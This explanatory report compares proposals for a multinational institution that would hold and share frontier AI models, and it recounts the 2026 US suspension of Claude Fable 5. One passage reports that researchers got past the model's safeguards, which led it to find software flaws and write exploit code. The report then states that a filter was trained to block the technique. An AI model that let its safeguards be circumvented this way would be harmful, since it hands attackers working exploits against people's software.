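# Sharing frontier AI models through a multinational public institution

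## What does it mean to share a frontier model through an international institution?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best capability available at the time. Companies build nearly all of these models, and most of the leading ones come from the United States and China. Each developer decides who may use its model and on what terms. Researchers, think tanks and officials have proposed that a group of states jointly own or run a public body that would hold frontier models and let its members use them under international supervision. No such institution exists, and the proposals differ widely, even on what it would mean for a member state to "have" a model.

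A frontier model is one "at or near the best", so which models qualify changes over time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defines the frontier by compute, meaning the amount of calculation used in training. It counts a training run as frontier if it is larger than any before it, and put that level at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A regulator can count operations before a model exists but can test its capability only afterwards. By either measure, a model drops off the frontier once better ones appear. An institution that received only one model would soon be sharing an ordinary one, so its members would need a steady supply of new models.

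### Running a model and possessing one

A model's weights are numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine what text it produces from a given input. To set the weights during training, computers run the model on a stretch of text, compare its prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this across trillions of words. Training takes weeks or months on thousands of chips that must stay synchronized, and a single fault can stall it. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes how Swiss institutions trained a public model, Apertus, on a national supercomputer. The engineers had to build a more resilient software platform because long training jobs have different requirements from the supercomputer's usual scientific work.

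Running a finished model, called inference, does not change its weights. Each request is a short, independent job, and one server with a handful of suitable chips can answer many of them. A state that could never train a frontier model may therefore be able to run one if it is given the weights.

Whoever holds a copy of the model's weights can run the model without anyone's permission. They can also fine-tune it (train it further for their own purposes), remove its safeguards, and make more copies. Once a copy has left the institution, no one can reliably recall it. Hosted access gives members much less control, because the institution keeps the weights and members can only send requests over a network. The institution can then monitor how members use the model, cap their use, replace the model overnight, or cut a member off. Holding the weights protects a member from being cut off, but it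 also means the institution can't stop that member from misusing the model.

Sharing a frontier model also affects the company that built it. Chatham House, the London policy institute, noted in 2024 that outside researchers may need to copy a model to test it properly, and that copying could damage the developer's business and spread the model before anyone has tested it enough. There are several options between merely permitting use of a model and handing over an unrestricted copy, including a licensed national operator and sealed hardware that hides the weights from its host.

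### The path of one request

Suppose a labour ministry in one member state asks the model to compare its draft employment law with the laws of twelve neighbours, and the model runs in the institution's data centre in another member state. The table shows the path of the request, based on the kind of route that commercial model services use today.

| Where the request is | What happens | Who could refuse | Who could record or read |
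|---|---|---|---|
| The ministry | An official types the question and attaches the draft; software encrypts both and sends them | The ministry, by barring the official or the topic | The ministry has the full text |
| The public network | Carriers pass the encrypted data across borders | A carrier, or a government that orders it to block the connection | Carriers can log the two ends, the time and the volume, but cannot read the text |
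| The institution's gateway | Software decrypts the request, checks the ministry's credentials and remaining quota, and may screen for forbidden uses | The institution | The institution can read the text and store it with the ministry's identity |
| The chips that run the model | The model computes an answer piece by piece | The builder's training may cause the model to decline | Whoever controls the machines, since the text normally sits unencrypted in their memory |
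| The way back | A second filter may check the answer; the gateway encrypts it and returns it | The institution, by withholding the answer | The institution can store the answer beside the question |

Encryption protects the draft law in transit but not at the gateway. This hardly matters for an ordinary question, but it may determine whether a ministry uses the service at all for a cabinet paper or a military plan.

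The supervising body checks whether the institution and its users follow the agreed rules. Those rules might let it read every log, read a sample, or see only monthly counts. A supervisor that reads every log has the best chance of catching a member that seeks help with a weapon, but it also sees members' unpublished work, such as a draft employment law that the country's parliament has not yet seen.

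Two parties not listed in the table could also see or interfere with the request. If a company supplied the model, its licence might require reports on use. The country hosting the data centre could order the operator to open its logs or switch off its machines. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has some protection against such orders because its founding convention makes it an intergovernmental organisation with privileges and immunities. Chatham House considers it better insulated from politics than any national laboratory as a result. A shared institution would want the same protection for its logs and machines. If it rented the machines from a cloud company, that company's home government might also claim authority over them.

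The ministry's request would take much the same route to a commercial service. The institution changes who owns the gateway and who writes its rules. Each member state has one vote on CERN's council. If the institution copied that arrangement, the ministry's government would have a vote on what the gateway refuses and how long it keeps the text, though it could be outvoted. A prudent ministry would keep a second supplier, which is not technically hard. *Beyond Pre-Training* (2026), on running foundation models on public supercomputers, cites LiteLLM, a free gateway program that reaches more than a hundred model services through one format.

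### Building, holding, distributing and supervising

"Sharing a model" combines four jobs that separate organisations can do. Building means training the model. Holding means storing the weights and protecting them from theft. Distributing means letting others use the model, either through hosted access or by giving them copies. Supervising means checking that everyone, including the institution, follows the rules.

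Dutch universities already separate the first three. *Towards Democratized Academic LLM Hosting* (2026) describes GPT-NL, a national project to build a language model from scratch, alongside platforms on which institutions host models for their own staff and students, and teaching tools that use commercial models. A Dutch student can therefore use a university service that runs on a model built elsewhere. The Swiss developers of Apertus instead published its weights, which made the model available worldwide but left them unable to control who uses it.

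An international institution can also distribute technology it did not build. The 2023 paper *International Institutions for Advanced AI* proposed a "Frontier AI Collaborative" to spread access to advanced AI, and likened it to Gavi, the vaccine alliance, and to the nuclear fuel bank of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Gavi does not manufacture vaccines, and the IAEA did not enrich the uranium in its bank. The paper proposed a second body for safety research, which would supply researchers with computing resources and advanced models.

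Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, proposes two international bodies in a plan summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024). One facility would carry out all frontier training runs and share the resulting models, and a separate agency would supervise the sharing. The agency would also have leverage over states, because only countries that had signed a verifiable commitment to safe computing practices could import chips in large quantities. Keeping the two bodies separate is useful because an institution that inspects itself has a reason to overlook its own problems.

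The four jobs also make different demands on a state. Building the model requires the largest single expense, and holding it requires secrecy. Distribution costs more with every added user, and supervision requires the legal power to see what members would rather hide. A government that agrees to pay for a training run has not necessarily agreed to let inspectors read its ministries' requests to the model.

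### The meanings of "CERN for AI"

Most of the public discussion uses the name "CERN for AI". European governments founded CERN in 1954 to build accelerators that none of them could afford alone, and it had 23 member states when Chatham House wrote about it. The name suggests the same pooling of money and talent, but it does not specify what the pool would pay for. The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects under the label. They include a publicly funded counterweight to AI companies, an institute that tests models for safety, a scheme to secure computing power for Europe, and a joint project to build frontier models.

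The European versions lean towards research, and none would require a frontier model that a labour ministry could use. CLAIRE, a network of European AI researchers, has campaigned since 2018 for publicly owned AI infrastructure with advanced research around it, according to its *CERN for AI*. In July 2024, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. The Next Web's *CERN for AI may be the EU’s ‘last chance’* (2024) reported the pledge and noted that few details existed. Europe's intergovernmental laboratories then offered their own experience as a foundation in *A European Strategy for AI in Science* (2025), which emphasises AI as a tool for scientists.

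In October 2025, the European Commission published a strategy for AI in science as a step towards its "CERN for AI". In *The RAISE trilemma*, Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, objected that the strategy mixed three projects: computing time for academics, an agency to fund bold inventions, and a true frontier laboratory. The think tank had itself argued for an institution with frontier-scale ambitions, devoted to trustworthy AI, with €35 billion for computing over three years. A Science|Business headline, *The European Commission is playing with words*, was blunter about the gap between the Commission's language and its initiatives.

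Other authors mean something closer to arms control. Gary Marcus, in *A CERN for AI and the Global Governance of AI*, wants a joint effort on safety research. Chatham House points out that such a body probably would not control the most capable models and would depend on companies for access to them. That access would be for its researchers, and it would have little to pass on to governments. Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, favours a single civilian development effort that pools the resources of many countries and companies, though he is not sure it is the right overall plan. *We can prevent AI disaster* goes furthest and presents a consortium called MAGIC as the world's only lawful developer of advanced AI.

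Even the CERN-style proposals that include building a model do not settle who may use it, and the comparison with CERN is little help here. Physicists share an accelerator by taking turns on it, whereas a trained model is a file that can be copied and is useful to tax offices and criminals alike. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), an Oxford proposal for a partnership of "bridge powers" (roughly, middle powers with substantial AI resources), names both Airbus and CERN as precedents. Airbus is the better guide to distribution because it makes a product that customers use.

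### The nearest real projects

On 15 October 2026 CERN itself signed a statement of intent with Mistral, a French AI company, to develop a "Large Physics Model" trained on billions of simulated proton collisions. At present a chain of specialised programs turns detector signals into identified particles. A single model would learn the whole chain, and could also flag unexpected signals or help assess designs for future detectors. CERN has collected about an exabyte (a million terabytes) of data for such work from its main collider so far, and expects ten times as many collisions after an upgrade around 2030.

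Of all current projects, CERN's planned Large Physics Model has the most solid institution behind it, a treaty organisation with member states and a council. But it would not be a frontier model, since it would not draft laws or write software, and so far CERN has only stated an intention to build it. CERN's chief information officer, Enrica Porcari, speaks of capabilities that the whole physics community can share, but the announcement does not include a budget, specify who would own the weights, or set out access rules for member governments or any outside supervision.

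Project Tapestry has nearly the opposite strengths. The AI Alliance (2026), a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched it in April to train open models jointly across borders. Participants would build a common base model and then adapt it into national versions under their own control. The project addresses a real weakness of downloading open weights. A country that only downloads them has had no part in choosing the data and design behind them, as the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* page argues.

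The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* shares model weights between sites and leaves the training data where it is. In this technique, each site usually trains a copy of the model on its own data, sends out the changed weights and continues from a merged version. On 1 September 2026, the project announced on its website that four sites had trained and tuned shared models without moving any training data. The sites were at BharatGen (India's government-backed model project), at Monash University in Australia, in Sydney and in Virginia. The project calls this "a first result, not a finished answer". The AI Alliance later described the work as two proofs of concept, one of them joint training between BharatGen and Monash. The Alliance's release doesn't give the models' size or compare them with leading models.

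Joint training of this kind has also worked inside a single government. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) reports on the training of a language model across three United States nuclear security laboratories and on fine-tuning across four Department of Energy supercomputers. Memory, reliability and synchronisation between sites all needed attention, even though one government oversaw all the laboratories. Tapestry's trials must also work across national borders, which adds to those difficulties. Secrecy remains a concern too, because model weights can retain passages of their training text, so sharing the weights may reveal some of the data that a country has kept within its borders.

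Tapestry is not a public institution of states either. A non-profit research organisation hosts it, and the launch plan in the AI Alliance's April release would give representatives of the major contributing organisations seats on its board. Governments take part through bodies such as BharatGen, or through talks like those Vietnam's leaders held with the project in New York. Its base model is to be open, so the project would not need to divide access among members and could not withdraw it. Yann LeCun, the project's chief science adviser, described it in the AI Alliance's June announcement as a test of whether frontier AI can be built as open infrastructure. The September trials tested a much earlier step, whether four sites could train together.

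## Why would states want a shared source when they can buy or download models?

A government that wants a frontier model can usually buy access by subscribing to a developer's service, directly or through a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft, and paying for what it uses. It can also download open weights for free and run them on its own machines. Joint ownership is worthwhile only if both options fall short in some way. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, the Oxford proposal of November 2025, argues in detail that they do.

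### Dependency or weakness

In 2025 the United States controlled about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. The Blueprint argues from this concentration that a mid-sized economy probably cannot develop frontier models alone, which leaves it with two bad choices. If it adopts American or Chinese systems, it becomes dependent on the supplying state, which could copy sensitive data that passes through the models, hold back the best capabilities, or threaten to cut off the service. If it limits its use of foreign systems to avoid this dependence, it falls behind other countries in productivity, science and military power. The gap could widen quickly once AI systems help to develop their successors. Public services are especially exposed because citizens can't opt out of services such as tax collection in the way that a company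 can change suppliers.

This argument holds only if supplying states are willing to restrict access and the substitutes are much worse. The case for joint development also requires the partnership to be less exposed to such restrictions than its members are now. The Blueprint concedes in a note that every option requires computing power, which in practice means American chips. A partnership would therefore still depend on the US government, but a cut-off would take longer to have an effect, because installed chips keep working after an export ban, whereas access to a hosted model can end within hours.

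The Blueprint compares four ways for a state to get a frontier model:

| Option | Close to the frontier? | Control | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import closed models | Yes, but several months behind, and the supplier can restrict access | Weak, since the supplier can deny service or change the licence | Low at first, with a high continuing dependency |
| Adopt open models | Behind by more than six months, perhaps further if security rules tighten | Partial, since some foreign dependence remains | Low |
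| Back national champions | Behind, because countries split their efforts | Partial, and champions may need large foreign shareholders | High for each country, with duplicated infrastructure |
| Form a multinational partnership | Achievable with pooled resources and well-chosen research bets | Strong, through joint governance and guaranteed access | Shared, with economies of scale |

The Blueprint, which advocates the partnership, rates it best on all three criteria. When the Blueprint appeared, the partnership was still a plan, while states were already buying models, downloading them and backing champions. Events in 2026 tested the Blueprint's judgement on imported models more directly than its other judgements.

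### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic gave roughly 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic did not release it to the public because attackers could use the same skill. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, the organisations used the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own code. They had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

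Anthropic then released a successor in two versions on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted, available only to vetted organisations. Three days later the US government barred all foreign nationals from using either version, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

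Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government had learned of their report. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the technique led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic tested older models on the same material, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

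Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in making the bypass look minor. The government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, as Anthropic complained the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), so outsiders cannot easily judge whether the order was proportionate. But a US official confirmed the order, and National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

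The Blueprint was right that a supplying state might cut off a commercial model, and one did so within eight months of its publication. The damage was limited because Anthropic's other models stayed available, and a ministry that had been using Fable 5 could switch to Claude Opus 4.8. For 19 days the ministry lost only what Fable 5 could do that Opus 4.8 couldn't, as did American users. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the settlement as a "fragile truce".

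The episode also changed the terms of ordinary purchases. With Fable 5, Anthropic had begun to require that customer data be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to defeat the safeguards. The company considered this necessary for safety, but a government buyer might reasonably see it as the exposure of sensitive data that the Blueprint warned about.

### Which governments got the restricted models

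Fable 5 was on general sale, so foreign buyers got it on the same day as Americans. The Blueprint's estimate of "several months behind" is too pessimistic for models on general sale. It fits restricted models much better, because a government needs the developer's agreement to get access and, in practice, the US government's as well.

| Who | Admitted | Refused or delayed |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Mythos Preview before its April release; GPT-6 Astra before its September release | Mythos 5.1, launched on 1 September |
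| European Union, including its cybersecurity agency ENISA | OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in May; Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra by September | Mythos 5 for more than three months after Anthropic's first offer; Mythos 5.1 |
| Organisations in more than 15 countries | Project Glasswing from 2 June, subject to security requirements | Mythos 5 from 12 June; foreign access stayed uncertain after the controls ended |

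Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was the only known entity outside the United States with early access to Mythos, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*. It also helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. But in September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not submitted its newest restricted model, Mythos 5.1, to the institute before release, although American organisations had received it.

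The report that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK's safety testing body is well supported. Bloomberg also reported it, citing a person familiar with the matter. When ITPro asked the British government about it for *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, a spokesperson did not deny it and pointed out that the institute had just tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model. The reason is much less certain. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to hold the model back, but Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which relays the Financial Times story, notes that nobody had confirmed this. Anthropic declined to comment, but had said earlier that it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. By 25 September, OpenAI was also reported to be considering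 withholding a new model, and Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported Anthropic's second refusal within a month.

The European Union did not have access to Mythos at first and had to negotiate for it. Anthropic told Brussels that it needed Washington's permission, and the US administration generally opposed sharing so powerful a model with other governments, according to CNBC sources cited in Investor.bg's *Anthropic дава на ЕС достъп до АІ модела си Mythos*. Anthropic and the EU also had to settle how much access the company would have to European systems while the EU used the model. The June export controls complicated the talks. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, when its access became public, but Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reported that the agency would not receive Mythos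 5.1, which had come out nine days earlier.

The question hasn't come up for most other countries. The Financial Times named 14 countries whose organisations joined Glasswing in June, and Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces the list. It includes Australia, Canada, India, Japan, South Korea and eight European states, but no country in Africa, Latin America or the Middle East. Anthropic described the new members as organisations, mostly providers of critical infrastructure. A power company's admission does not give its government the model, and none of these arrangements gave anyone outside Anthropic the weights.

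### How far downloading solves the problem

Open weights offer the simplest protection against an order like the one in June, since no government can recall a downloaded copy. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. The Blueprint is inconsistent about the lag. Its comparison table puts it at more than six months, but a few pages later it gives only three months for some models and capabilities. Epoch's estimate falls between the two, so it does not support the Blueprint's warning of a widening gap, although the three figures may not measure the same thing.

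A four-month delay matters little to a labour ministry comparing employment laws, but it matters more to a team defending a power grid. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months, and that some might release them without safeguards. Attackers can download an open model on the same day as defenders, so a country that relies on downloads doesn't get the months that Glasswing's members had to repair their software first.

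The Blueprint raises two further objections to relying on open models. Some licences restrict use, and Meta's licence for its Llama models bars most military applications. Security agencies might also stop developers from publishing the most capable models. The restrictions of June 2026 applied to closed models, but an official worried about a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards is unlikely to welcome the release of open weights, since any user can remove their safeguards. A state that relies on open models therefore needs companies to keep publishing them.

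National champions would reduce that dependence, but the Blueprint's doubts about them look justified. France's Mistral has just raised $3.5 billion for its data centres, according to The National. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, estimates that a jointly built frontier programme would cost around $500 billion over four years. Mistral's round is less than one per cent of that. Leicht thinks a group of allied democracies should pay for the programme, but they would have to take that money away from other uses.

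### What else the money could buy

Critics of joint development can accept that dependence is dangerous and still argue that $500 billion would reduce the danger more if governments spent it differently. The cheapest alternative is to use several suppliers, which worked in 2026. The EU had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in May, while its talks with Anthropic dragged on. Britain's institute tested GPT-6 Astra when it could not test Mythos 5.1, and ENISA was testing both Astra and Mythos 5 in September, as BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported. But both suppliers are American. A second American supplier protects a government against one company's decision but offers little protection against a decision by Washington, which is the risk that the June order exposed. To reduce that risk, a state needs a Chinese supplier, open weights, or a model from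 elsewhere.

A more ambitious alternative is to give frontier companies reasons not to cut off access. Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that middle powers host secure data centres for these companies in return for guaranteed access, adopt AI so widely that the companies would lose heavily by cutting them off, and buy shares in the companies once they are publicly traded. Forethought also argues that much of AI's economic value will arise outside the United States, because most of the inputs that complement AI are there. On this view, a country can get rich by using AI well without owning the model, just as it can benefit from electricity without owning a turbine factory.

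These measures would not guarantee access. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to keep Fable 5 running for what it described as hundreds of millions of users, but it switched the model off on the day the order arrived. An American company would still be subject to American law if it used a data centre in Lisbon or Seoul. Wide adoption and shareholdings could still help, since they give the companies a reason to lobby their own government, and a long ban would cost them more than the 19-day one did. But a country that has rebuilt its public services around foreign models also has more to lose in a dispute.

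Others would keep cooperation but drop the aim of independence. The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) advises countries to consider each component, such as chips, data and models, separately when deciding what to build at home and what to get from trusted partners. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, calls AI independence unattainable for middle powers and favours small coalitions whose members have complementary strengths. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four approaches, including alignment with a superpower. An aligned state gets advanced technology quickly without paying to develop it, but Chatham House warns that such a state has few options if the superpower's priorities change. Britain's loss of early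 access to Mythos 5.1 is a mild example of this risk, whoever made the decision.

The value of these alternatives depends on what AI is mainly used for. In *A roadmap for AI middle powers*, Leicht argued that economic ties are enough while AI remains a predominantly civilian technology, because both sides gain from the trade. They stop being enough once countries need near-frontier models to defend themselves and the leading state guards those models for its own security. He wrote at the time that obvious security applications had "failed to manifest so far". Mythos's skill at finding software flaws has since provided one and led to the 2026 restrictions.

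### Futures in which a shared source would matter

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) reduces the choice to two variables, the speed of progress at the frontier and the "frontier premium", which is the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives. Together they give four possible worlds. Fast progress with a large gap is "Chokepoint World". The other three, with slower progress, a smaller gap or both, are "Adopt for Advantage", "Transform or Die" and "Tiered Access".

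In Chokepoint World, huge amounts of computing power bring dramatic gains. Developers learn to prevent distillation, the practice of training a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. The United States then has the means and a motive to restrict its best systems, and the Carnegie article treats the events of June 2026 as an early sign of this. States would value a shared source most in this world, because downloading would no longer be an adequate substitute. They would also find it hardest to create, since the chip controls that protect the American lead would deny a new competitor hardware. Winter-Levy and his co-authors suggest that some middle powers should instead look for a position in the supply chain that makes Washington reluctant to cut them off. The Netherlands has one such position through ASML, the Dutch company that makes the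 lithography machines used for advanced chips.

Joint development becomes much more practical if the gap is large but progress is slow, because the partners have time to build data centres and settle their disputes, and each model they train stays useful for longer. These conditions most favour a shared institution that builds its own models.

When progress is fast but open models soon match each new frontier system, joint training looks like a poor investment. A jointly trained model might be out of date before its owners agree on the next budget. States would do better to spend on adoption and on computers to run models that others publish. When progress is slow and the gap between open and frontier models is small, states can take their time buying or downloading models, and they have little reason to share a frontier model.

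Access to a frontier model may matter more for some uses of AI than for others. The four-month lag suggests that it adds little for office work. For cyber defence, governments spent much of 2026 negotiating for one company's model, which suggests that they thought it added a lot. A shared source could therefore be worth having for a few sensitive tasks, even if ministries kept buying models for everything else.

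A joint model might also be worth having without reaching the frontier. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities alone, but that together they can preserve "meaningful technological agency". A joint model some months behind the best would have covered most of what foreign users lost in June, and its owners could negotiate with American suppliers with a fallback in place. Yet a collection of open models on publicly owned computers would provide much of the same protection for a small fraction of $500 billion. A partnership that wants to train its own frontier models has to justify the extra cost, and the strongest justification is the risk that the best open models will stop appearing.

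## Which designs have been proposed, and what access would each give?

At least six proposals published between 2023 and 2026 describe a shared institution in enough detail to compare. Three would add a new supplier of frontier models. They are the Frontier AI Collaborative in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, the European laboratory in the Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, and the partnership of middle powers in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*.

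The other three designs aim for a single developer. The first is MAGIC, the Multinational Artificial General Intelligence Consortium. The second, described in Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, is a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies that would gradually take in the remaining frontier projects. The third is the philosopher William MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", described in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) and named after the intergovernmental organisation that built a shared satellite network. By AGI he means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can, which he notes is a much higher bar than some people set.

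| Design | Who may join | Rival development | What members receive | What non-members receive | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Collaborative (2023) | A broad group of states, perhaps only those that accept AI rules | Allowed | Affordable access, with help on skills and infrastructure | No set entitlement; possible protection from defensive uses of its models | Whether to build models or buy access; whether to found a new body or adapt an old one |
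| MAGIC (2023) | States that sign its moratorium | Banned | An equitable share of the benefits | AI built for narrow tasks | How to win agreement to the ban and enforce it |
| European "CERN for AI" (2025) | EU and EEA states, Britain, Switzerland and Canada at first; others later | Allowed | Full members: votes and the most sensitive models. Partial members: cloud products and non-sensitive research | Openly published models; places for some universities and companies in particular programmes | The majority needed for strategic decisions; whether to set democratic standards for members |
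| Belfield's allied partnership (2025) | The United States, its allies and companies | Gradually absorbed | Advanced chips and a share of the benefits | No advanced chips for states without certified AI regulation | Whether training will keep needing vast numbers of chips, as the plan assumes |
| Oxford Blueprint (2025) | Middle powers with AI talent, data and computing capacity | Allowed | "Guaranteed, cheap access" | Possible research partnerships | The form of access; who the founders are |
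| Intelsat for AGI (2026) | Nine founding states; then other states and very large companies | Only with the institution's permission | Profits and votes in proportion to investment; the right to buy advanced chips | In good standing: paid model access, AI trade and a little equity. Otherwise: no AI-related trade | The permanent terms, due within five years of AGI or by 2045 |

### Adding a supplier

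*International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggests that the Frontier AI Collaborative might never train a model itself, because frontier training costs so much. It could instead contract with existing developers for access, or pay them to build what its members need. Several of the paper's eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which could win such contracts.

The Collaborative's main purpose would be to reach people whom the market serves badly. A commercial model may handle their language poorly or cost too much, and its developer may refuse the deeper access that local programmers need to adapt it. The Collaborative would negotiate on their behalf, as Gavi does when it buys vaccines in bulk, and would pay for training and infrastructure. More speculatively, the paper suggests that membership and access to the models could reward states that agree to regulate AI more strictly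 or to restrict military uses.

These two aims conflict. Serving neglected populations calls for wide membership, but a reward works only if the institution withholds it from states that refuse the terms. The paper also warns that the Collaborative may have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends, since the same general-purpose model can help a hospital or a weapons programme. The Collaborative might therefore exclude a poor country with an aggressive government, even though its people are among those it is meant to serve.

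The paper gives another reason to doubt the Collaborative as a development scheme. Many countries lack computers, internet connections and trained people, so access to a model would not help them much by itself. This objection has become stronger since 2023, because a government can now download a model close to the frontier but still needs staff who know how to use it.

The Centre for Future Generations proposes a research institution that could one day work at the frontier. Access to each model would depend on how dangerous it was. At first, the institution would publish its models' weights. If a model seemed too risky to publish, the institution would license the weights to qualified companies, which would fund its research in return and sell services based on the model. If a model raised extreme security concerns, the institution would keep the weights in-house, and a new product team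 would answer customers' requests directly.

Membership would matter little while the institution published all its models, because a labour ministry in any country could download them. Once the institution began to license weights, the ministry would become a customer of a licensed company. For the most dangerous models, a ministry in a member country would be a customer of the institution itself, which its government would partly control. Membership would therefore become more valuable as models became more dangerous, but the ministry would have less control over the model it used.

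The Centre wrote this plan in early 2025, when it could expect to start by publishing models openly. Since then, Anthropic has restricted access to Mythos Preview, and an institution that reached the frontier today would probably have to license or host its best models from the start.

The Centre would also limit access among its members. Full members would pay substantially more than partial members and could use models from the higher of two security tiers. The Centre could still refuse a company from a full member state if the company had worrying ties to an untrusted government. If a state broke the rules, the Centre could suspend its voting rights and restrict its access to sensitive technology. It could expel a state for a serious breach, such as passing that technology on.

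The Oxford proposal promises its members more but gives less detail. According to the Blueprint, guaranteed access to the joint models would let members' companies automate work without depending on foreign suppliers. The founders would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally for members, release them openly or combine these options; the Blueprint assumes licensing only as an illustration. The proposal focuses on the computers needed for training, so members would decide separately how to run the finished models.

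The value of the guarantee depends on that decision. A member could still use licensed weights after a dispute with the other partners, but it might lose access to a centrally run service. Open release would give the firmest guarantee, but everyone else would get the same model, so members' industries would lose the "privileged" access that the Blueprint counts among the main benefits.

The Blueprint also suggests that access could increase with each member's contribution of money, computing capacity, data or staff, so a small contributor might be guaranteed very little. It gives one reason to expect generous access: partners with different interests would struggle to agree to withhold a model from everyone, whereas a single government faces few such obstacles. This argument is plausible for a general ban, but weaker when all the other members want to exclude one.

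### Replacing the other developers

The main argument for a single developer is safety. When several developers are closely matched, one that pauses to study a worrying model may lose its lead to a less careful rival. MacAskill argues in his Forethought note that a project without close rivals could slow down at dangerous moments, and that pauses of even a few months could be hugely valuable. Such a project could also put helpful uses ahead of military ones, and its weights would be easier to protect from theft. He thinks most of the benefit would come from combining this monopoly with limits on the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship.

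MAGIC's members would establish its monopoly through a global moratorium on all other development of advanced general-purpose AI, but would let companies continue to build systems for narrow tasks. The proposal doesn't address whether states would agree to this or which laws would enforce it, so it gives governments little help in judging whether the moratorium is achievable.

Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies agree on a pilot project, run it, and increase their investment in line with the results. They would then bring the remaining projects into the joint project, and finally seek agreements with adversaries. He argues that a joint project would be more legitimate and less open to misuse than one run by a technology company or a single state.

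Belfield's proposed limits on chip imports would give other states a reason to cooperate. He compares them with nuclear export controls, which cover types of dual-use equipment that each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, so governments would have fewer suppliers to watch. The scheme assumes that better models will keep requiring huge concentrations of chips. Belfield accepts that the case for the scheme would weaken considerably if developers found much more efficient methods, or learned to spread training across many sites, as Project Tapestry is trying to do.

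MAGIC's monopoly would make membership more valuable, but it would also make disputes more dangerous. Users who lost Fable 5 could turn to other models, whereas if MAGIC switched off a model, its members would have no other lawful source of advanced AI. A government that lost a vote on the terms of access would have to accept them or do without. The Blueprint and the European plan avoid this problem because other suppliers would remain. However, neither could slow frontier development, because American and Chinese companies could carry on while the institution paused to test a model.

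### Countries "in good standing"

MacAskill gives more attention than the other proposals to states that stay outside. He wants them to gain from the arrangement, so that they have less reason to steal the weights or start a dangerous race. The draft treaty in his Forethought note sets two conditions for a non-member to be in good standing:

- It has verifiably not tried to train a model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations without the institution's permission. This is ten times the level that Belfield used to define frontier training, and the institution could change it.
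- It has not carried out cyberattacks or other aggressive acts against member countries.

A similar rule on training would let members exceed the threshold only if the institution approved and they accepted checks that the new model could not meaningfully automate AI research. This makes the plan closer to a licensing system than to MAGIC's outright ban, although the institution issuing the licences would also compete with the applicants.

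A non-member that met both conditions could buy access to some of the institution's models over a network and trade in products made with AI. It would also receive commitments that nobody in the arrangement would use AI to violate its sovereignty, and a fair share of resources that AI made newly valuable. Countries in good standing would divide 10 per cent of the institution's equity, half of it in equal parts and half by population. If 190 countries qualified, one with 1 per cent of their combined population would own about 0.08 per cent of the institution. Even that small stake could be valuable, because the institution would have a monopoly on a technology that could be extremely profitable.

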